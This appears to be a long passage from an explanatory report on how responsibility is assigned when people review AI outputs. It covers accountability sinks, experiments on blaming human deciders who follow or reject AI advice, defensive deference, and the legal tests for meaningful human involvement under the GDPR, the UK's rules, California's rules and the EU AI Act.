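Reviewers can also notice patterns. In 2021, naviHealth's own staff saw that patients on intravenous antibiotics were losing coverage. A fully automated process would have had nobody in a position to see this. Green's evidence is a strong reason not to approve a bad tool because a person will check it, but a much weaker reason to remove the person, especially where the institution has never given reviewers the time or freedom to do the job well.

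### Accountability sinks

NaviHealth's staff raised concerns, but a senior manager later told STAT that the company had not heard of them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls an arrangement that loses information in this way an *accountability sink*. It is a rule book, procedure or computer system that leaves no identifiable person responsible for a decision. People harmed by the decision cannot reach anyone able to change it, and those who could change the system do not learn that it went wrong.

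Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after that. Her daughter told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls to find out why the payments had stopped and where her mother could go. Millam's bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for all her treatment. When other families shouted at Lynch, she told them she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision.

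An institution can produce both a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame, and an accountability sink, where there is no one to blame. The claimant in the benefits case may find nobody who can restore his payments, and the agency may still blame the caseworker if a newspaper reports his story.

Some limits on personal discretion are worth having. If coordinators could extend a stay whenever they liked, families who shouted would probably get more days than quieter ones. Fixed criteria protect the quieter families, provided someone who can correct a decision will hear their objections.

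### What only the deployer can change

A conscientious caseworker can work late, accept a poor rating or make a phone call that nobody asked for. This helps her current claimant, but it doesn't change the conditions that the next caseworker will face.

| Limit on the decision | What the caseworker can do | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too many claims | Skip checks or miss her quota | Hire staff, or send fewer claims for review |
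| A target tied to the score | Miss it and risk her job | Drop it, or count wrongful suspensions as well |
| Hidden reasons | Ask the vendor, perhaps without an answer | Refuse to buy a tool that hides them |
| Refusing takes more work than approving | Do the extra work | Ask for the same written reasons either way |

The deployer can also find mistakes that nobody reports. Most people do not appeal, so the agency could have experienced staff reassess a random sample of unchallenged suspensions without seeing the scores. If many were wrong, it could reopen similar cases and change the threshold. A caseworker cannot do this, because she does not see her colleagues' files and, like naviHealth's coordinators, may never learn what happened to the people whose payments stopped.

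## Whom do people blame, and do deciders feel responsible?

If a newspaper reports a wrongful suspension, its readers will form a view of who is to blame. The caseworker will have her own view, and she may have guessed theirs before she made the decision. An experiment can show how observers assign blame, how responsible deciders feel, or whether either changes what deciders do. Findings on one of these questions often don't apply to the others.

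### Following advice and defying it

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured blame by how much people would spend to punish someone for a choice. Sixty people each chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Some first read advice written by another person or by GPT-4, urging either the selfish or the generous choice. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the decider.

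The decider's choice had the largest effect on punishment. Evaluators spent an average of 5.27 points on punishing a selfish choice and 1.96 on punishing a generous one. The advice had a smaller effect. Evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice when the decider had received no advice, 4.34 when the decider had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 when the decider had defied generous advice. Following selfish advice therefore saved a selfish decider about 13 pence.

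Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no measurable difference to the punishment. It made a small difference when Leib and colleagues asked the evaluators to divide 100 points of responsibility between decider and adviser. If the decider had followed selfish advice, a human adviser received 37.8 points and an AI 35.7. A human adviser whose generous advice had been defied received only 15.9 points, so the gap between followed and defied advice was about ten times the gap between human and AI advisers.

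The two-point difference may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish someone. The evaluators could punish only the decider, so they may also not have thought much about the adviser. Either way, the caseworker's position is different, because she gained nothing from the suspension and did not know it was wrong.

### Adviser, teammate or agent

A larger difference appears when people think of the AI as a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. An audit held the team responsible without establishing which member had erred. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between a human member and a partner, either another employee or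 an AI.

The human's share of responsibility was between 7 and about 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. The effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve and we picked one participant at random from each group, the participant judging the AI team would assign the human more responsibility about 57% of the time for the smallest effect and 69% for the largest.

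Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as less free to choose. In the experiment that measured perceived freedom, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not account for the effect. In the version with serious harm, participants mostly split responsibility almost evenly between two human employees, but their answers varied about twice as much when one partner was an AI. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank's managers or the vendor.

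Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes three versions of a legal decision, in which the AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Participants rated the two separately, so the total could change. Between the last two versions, the AI's rating rose by 1.54 points and the human's fell by only 0.57. But the scenarios stated how much authority the human kept, so participants may partly have repeated what they had just read.

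When an AI takes the harmful action itself, people may think it was better able than its user to foresee the harm. The 50 participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 out of 100 and the human's at 38.1. They also thought the outcome would have been less likely without the AI than without the human.

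These findings are compatible because the researchers compared different things. A caseworker may be blamed more when she works with an AI than with a human partner, but less than if the AI had played a smaller part. Blame may also vary with observers' beliefs about AI. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, asked 48 people to divide responsibility between an analyst and an AI, before and after an error. Those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect assigned less responsibility to the analyst and more to the AI both times. People who considered themselves experts on AI assigned it more responsibility only after the error. Both patterns need confirmation from a larger study.

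### Mock jurors and medical mistakes

For doctors, blame can mean losing a lawsuit. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who use AI. In March 2020, they asked US adults about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

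Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives average US ratings for both years, from the 1,356 and 1,202 participants who remained after exclusions.

| Dose the physician gave | What the AI had recommended | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
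| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the high dose instead of the standard one lowered it by 0.68 and 0.29. This first effect, of going against the AI, shrank by about two thirds, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became common. The two experiments used different recruitment companies and question wording, so the difference may not reflect a change in attitudes.

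The pattern extends beyond the US and laypeople. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated accepting the advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31.

Participants in both experiments saw only decisions that ended badly, and whenever the physician rejected the AI's advice, the advice was right. Nobody rated a physician who protected the patient by rejecting bad advice, so the ratings do not show what people think of disagreeing with an AI in general.

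In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people read about lawsuits over two findings that radiologists had missed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

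When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, reports that learning the AI's error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

Jurors have good reason to want these figures. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, and an AI flags 27 of those along with 97 of the 970 normal scans. About 78% of its flags are then false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, even though the AI finds 90% of the bleeds. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged a bleed the radiologist missed might reasonably, but wrongly, think that dismissing the flag was reckless.

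Blame also depends on the radiologist's working routine. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The second reading may have made the radiologist seem more careful, even though they missed the bleed both times, but the experiment did not test why the ratings differed. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the bleed too.

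### What people think and what is fair

These studies measure attitudes, and people can be wrong about who deserves blame. Some of the differences are defensible. A radiologist who ignores an AI's flag may well be more at fault than one who never received a flag, because the flag is a reason to look again. If the AI also missed the bleeding, that is some evidence that the bleeding was hard to see. But the experiments have no independent measure of how much blame is right, so they cannot show whether 75% is too high.

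Participants in the bank experiments had no evidence about which team member had erred, yet in one experiment observers gave the human about 65 of the 100 points. An employee can expect similar judgments from other people, but whether she deserves them depends on what she knew and controlled. If people share a false assumption that the human was in charge, that assumption could itself create a moral crumple zone.

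Mock jurors also decide alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, however, and lawyers may use the percentages when deciding whether to settle.

### How responsible deciders feel

In three of their experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the bank employee. Participants accepted 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. They still assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others. In the last experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points alongside an AI, but gave an employee called Jo 64.1 in the same position. Someone in the caseworker's place may therefore be surprised by how harshly others judge her.

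Faas and colleagues had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. The last emergency always ended in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated their own responsibility.

Having only one available action made people feel much less responsible, and the number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in their ratings of responsibility. However, the ratings did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

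So a decider may need only one real alternative to feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to add a "pseudo-choice", an option that is available but useless. The caseworker's button for continuing payments could be one if she never has time to use it. She might still feel responsible for the suspensions, although the drone experiment did not test such an option.

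### From feeling responsible to acting on it

Accepting responsibility does not necessarily make people more careful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of people using self-driving vehicles. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not predict whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

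In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling doctors they are responsible improves their decisions. They randomly assigned 96 doctors in China to four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
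|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| They bore all of it | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Cues about it appeared when they disagreed with the AI | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference, but Liu and Wu's groups were too small to rule out a change of nine percentage points in either direction. The drop in the equal-sharing group could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence was clearly a worse guide to whether they were right. The cues helped most, but perhaps only because they prompted physicians to look again, regardless of any mention of responsibility.

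Earlier research found that accountability can reduce automation bias, but having to explain a decision to someone is different from reading a statement about who is responsible. A hospital should not expect better diagnoses just from adding such a statement to the screen.

### Defensive deference

The prospect of blame may also make decisions worse. *Defensive deference* means following AI advice against one's own judgement because one expects less blame for being wrong with the AI than for being wrong against it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in both radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

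Suppose a doctor must choose between her own treatment and the AI's. One of them is right, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. Let q be the probability that the AI is right, B₁ the blame for wrongly following it and B₂ the blame for wrongly rejecting it. A doctor who cares only about the patient follows the AI when q is above 50%. A doctor who cares only about blame follows it when the expected blame for following, (1 − q) × B₁, is less than the expected blame for rejecting, q × B₂. This happens when q exceeds B₁ / (B₁ + B₂).

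Among mock jurors, 50% sided against the radiologist when the AI was wrong and 75% did when it was right. If we use these figures for B₁ and B₂, the threshold falls to 40%. When q is between 40% and 50%, the doctor would give a treatment she believes is probably wrong. Telling jurors the error rates could move the threshold back towards 50% if it narrowed the gap between B₁ and B₂.

When radiologists defer to AI on scans, patients bear much of the burden. A radiologist who accepts a false flag avoids the risk of missing a bleed, but the patient has to go through further tests and the worry that comes with them.

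Some doctors already have this concern. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while two others thought AI could help them document and defend their decisions. Doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) considered their own clinical judgement the best protection against legal risk, but feared that they or their colleagues would default to the AI in a busy hospital. Because these are doctors' expectations, they do not establish how often doctors defer to AI.

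Bail decisions provide better evidence about behaviour. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges faced less serious consequences for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant caused trouble. The decisions are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

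Fear of blame may not be the only reason deciders follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which deciders treat a recommendation as a reference point, so a loss after departing from it matters more to them than an equal gain. As a result, they follow recommendations too often and make less use of their own knowledge. One remedy in the model is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain.

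The protection a recommendation offers can also be useful. Judges have a reason to be harsh because only their mistaken releases become known, and a lenient recommendation may offset this. In the benefits agency, however, the screen recommends only suspension, so a caseworker who continues a payment has no recommendation to point to if the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

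## When does the law treat the AI's output as the decision?

When a caseworker approves a score without really considering it, a court or regulator may treat the score as the decision and her approval as a formality. The agency then has more obligations to the claimant, and in the European Union it may have acted unlawfully. Most of these rules concern how an institution makes decisions, so they can apply even if every suspension was correct, whereas mock jurors judge someone after a mistake has done harm.

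### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU adopted a general version in 1995. Since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit payment clearly has such effects.

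An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A benefits agency would normally need a law of this kind. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as one reason a country might pass such a law.

European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Under that reading, an agency could escape the rule by having someone click a button. The guidelines require the person's part in the decision to be meaningful rather than a token review. Lawyers now usually call this the test of *meaningful human involvement*.

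Article 22 also refers to *profiling*, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice from the Dutch data protection authority to the government, gives the example of software that selects claims above a certain amount. This is profiling if the software selects them because large claims tend to be riskier, but not if it selects them because a different legal rate applies, since it then predicts nothing about the claimants. The fraud score in the benefits case is profiling, whether a claimant scores 0.10 or 0.82.

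### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

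The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself could be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
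2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. *The decision must affect the person significantly.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected applicants significantly, even though someone else formally refused them.

So a score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information people can demand about automated decisions, and the lender could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the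 court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid responsibility by pointing to a person who makes the final decision. A loan officer may have had OQ's file open and full authority to lend to her, but that did not matter if officers almost always followed the score.

The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it, and a percentage would be a poor test. Suppose caseworkers suspend 98 of every 100 claims that score 0.82. If the scores are accurate, about 82 of the 100 claims are fraudulent, so at least 16 or so of the suspended claimants are honest, and the caseworkers are doing little to find them. But if they suspended 98 of every 100 claims that scored 0.98, they might have read every file carefully. To judge how much the caseworkers rely on the score, a court would need to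 compare their decisions with those a careful reviewer would have made.

It is also uncertain whether the judgment would apply to the vendor in the benefits case. SCHUFA held data on OQ and calculated her score itself. If the vendor only sold the agency software, and the agency runs it on its own records, the agency calculates the scores. If the vendor scored claimants on its own servers from its own database and sold the results, its position would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

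### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking the prohibition in Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

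Uber's software monitored drivers for low customer ratings and for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software automatically deactivated accounts temporarily in both cases, and permanently if low ratings persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

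Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers contest suspensions, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure doesn't cover suspensions for suspected fraud or any other year.

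The authority's main objection, according to its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, was that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The chance to contest a suspension does not answer that objection, because a driver who wins a dispute after four days has still lost four days' fares.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and that the maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and in October the European Data Protection Board reported that no court had yet given a final ruling. Even if the fine stands, it will not settle how much a reviewer has to do, because the authority found that Uber had no reviewer. In the benefits case, a caseworker does at least act before the payments stop.

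### When the AI only chooses whom to check

Some agencies use a model only to choose which claims a person should examine. In its 2024 advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats that choice as an automated decision too, but usually not a significant one. An ordinary check that people can expect takes some of their time and makes their errors more likely to be found, and neither effect is normally significant. Effects that last, recur or spread to other areas may be. If the agency flagged the same claimant every time he moved, or passed his score to the housing office, Article 22 could apply to the flag itself, even if a person decided about each suspension.

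The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also expects the official to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the software selected this person correctly. The officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could not have met this requirement, because they received high-risk files without being given the reason for the rating.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does not tell employees when a model has referred a case, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The Dutch advice does not bind a British ministry, but the British regulator has proposed a similar requirement.

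### The British test

On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

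The more important change concerns decisions that fail the test. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as many decisions about disability benefits would.

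In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a draft explanation of the test. It lists five things a reviewer should do or have every time she makes a decision about a person. The table applies them to the caseworker.

| What the draft asks of the reviewer | The caseworker |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes, because she acts before the payments stop |
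| Is able to influence the outcome | Yes, with the button that continues payments |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Doubtful if refusing requires a supervisor's signature |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | No, if nobody has told her what 0.82 means or how the model treats people who move |
| Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | Only if eight minutes is long enough, and the screen shows the reasons |

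The ICO also says that spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, since that happens long before any decision about a particular person. An agency therefore could not rely on the official who set the threshold to show that a human was involved.

None of the five criteria covers time or workload, although the ICO calls the list non-exhaustive. This is a serious omission because a quota can easily turn review into a formality. The ICO paid more attention to working conditions in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its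 output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In late November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account, so its treatment of workload will matter more than the draft's.

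### California

California's rules on automated decision-making apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Technology does not count as substantially replacing human decision-making if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews the output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

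California's rules are close to the British draft but narrower than the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a Californian lender's staff understand a credit score, look at the rest of the file and may depart from the score, yet follow it 98% of the time. The lender could argue that the rules do not cover its scoring. In Europe, the 98% would be evidence that the score was the decision. An earlier Californian draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped this part before adopting the rules. Neither version would protect the caseworker's claimants, because a public benefits agency is not a business.

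### A score as one factor among others

American courts have mostly approached the question through the constitutional right to due process. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated his risk of reoffending as high, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

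Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score when the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider such a score along with other factors, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score must warn judges about its limits, including that it identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals.

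The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Such a statement is very hard to check, because the judge may sincerely believe it and still have been swayed. The European court avoided this problem in SCHUFA by relying on a finding about what lenders did across many applications, which does not depend on anyone's account of their own reasoning.

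The caseworker could easily satisfy the *Loomis* approach, because she has both the score and a reason of her own, the three changes of address. But the model was trained on investigations that singled out people who moved often, so his moves probably helped to produce the 0.82. If so, she would be recording one fact as two reasons. A court that wanted independent reasons would have to ask which facts the model had already used.

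### Do these rules reward nominal reviewers?

One objection to all such tests is that they give institutions a reason to hire people just to approve the AI's output. The table shows what an organisation gains under each rule if a regulator accepts that a person was meaningfully involved.

| Rule | Without meaningful involvement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | No prohibition |
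| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards, and stricter conditions for sensitive data | None of these safeguards required |
| California, for businesses from January 2027 | Duties to notify people, give them access to information and usually let them opt out | None of these duties |

An agency gains most from adding a human reviewer in the EU, where her involvement can make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. She may spend eight minutes on each claim and change almost no decisions. The claimant could be worse off than with a fully automated decision, because he loses the special rights that come with one. This is a specific case of Ben Green's complaint that human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable.

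Regulators have said repeatedly since 2017 that they examine what human reviewers do, and the ICO has applied this approach to recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. According to Mondaq, several of these employers did not realise or acknowledge this.

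Courts have also sometimes treated a decision as automated even though a person nominally reviewed it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an earlier case brought by drivers, in which Uber claimed that staff had reviewed certain dismissals for fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was not much more than symbolic and that Article 22 applied. This ruling is better evidence for the reply than the €825 million fine, because Uber said it had reviewers and the court examined what they had done.

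But an institution also considers how likely anyone is to check. PPC Land reports that Dutch authorities imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, and that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for human intervention. The French drivers complained in 2020, but the fine for automated deactivations came six years later, and an appeal is still pending. A driver whose account is deactivated in the middle of the night can at least tell that nobody reviewed it. The benefits claimant has no way of knowing whether the caseworker who signed his letter opened his file.

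The reply correctly describes what the law requires, but some institutions will probably behave as the objection predicts. Regulators could narrow the gap between law and practice by asking for reviewers' decisions in bulk and checking how often, and for whom, reviewers depart from the AI's output.

The UK's approach reduces the incentive in another way, because an agency that can lawfully admit its decisions are automated has less reason to pretend otherwise. The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, which would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for permitted automated decisions. It was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber. The drawback of both is that a claimant's safeguards may apply only after his payments have stopped. He can ask for a person to review his case, but his rent may be due before the review.

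### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, avoids much of this problem because its duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or revoke them.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. The Act also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

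Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since general warnings do not reliably prevent it. Article 14 does not set a minimum review time or require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. The developer could meet its duty with a clear screen and a good manual, and the agency could still allow the caseworker only eight minutes for review. Her claimants' protection would then depend on how strictly regulators interpret the agency's duty, as deployer, to support her.

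These duties also do not apply yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems (those not built into regulated products), they were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European benefits agency has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, if they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence decisions. One exempt category is systems that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment. The developer judges whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a vendor cannot exempt a fraud score by calling it preparatory on the grounds that the caseworker makes the decision.

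A tool that summarises claimants' files is a harder case. If it gives no score or prediction, the vendor could plausibly call its work preparatory. But if the summary mentions the three changes of address and omits the tenancy agreements, a caseworker with eight minutes may never learn that the agreements exist. She would make the decision herself and still suspend the same honest man's claim.

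## Who is liable when the advice was wrong?

A caseworker can review a score as carefully as the rules on automated decisions require and still suspend an honest claimant's benefits. To get compensation, the claimant has to find someone with a legal duty to pay it. Under *fault liability*, people pay for harm they caused by being careless. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for harm an employee wrongfully caused at work, even if the employer was careful. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for certain kinds of harm, such as injuries from a defective product, without proof that it was careless.

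### Doctors

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused the harm. In England, under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor meets the standard by acting as a responsible body of doctors would, provided that their view stands up to logical scrutiny. American courts traditionally asked what doctors customarily do, and many now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent if a competent doctor could have made the same mistake, but a doctor can't excuse a careless diagnosis just by showing that an AI system agreed with it.

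In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what a customary standard implies for doctors who use AI. The table follows their reasoning for cases where the patient is harmed.

| The AI recommended | The doctor gave | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, wrongly | Standard treatment | Not liable |
| Standard treatment, rightly | Unusual treatment | Liable |
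| Unusual treatment, wrongly | Unusual treatment | Liable |
| Unusual treatment, rightly | Standard treatment | Not liable |

Under this standard, the doctor is safest from liability if she gives the usual treatment, whatever the AI recommends. The AI is then least likely to change how she treats the patients it could help most, those for whom the usual treatment is wrong.

The last row may change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. If most hospitals use software that finds brain bleeds well, expert witnesses may testify that a careful radiologist takes its flags seriously. Patients could then sue doctors either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Mock jurors already tend to judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that the AI found. A court should still ask why the radiologist rejected the flag. If most of the system's flags are false alarms, a radiologist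 who looked at the scan again and saw nothing has a much better defence than one who dismissed the flag without checking.

The patient must also show that acting on the right advice would probably have prevented the harm. If surgeons could not have prevented it even with an immediate diagnosis, she may receive no compensation, however careless the radiologist was.

### Lawyers

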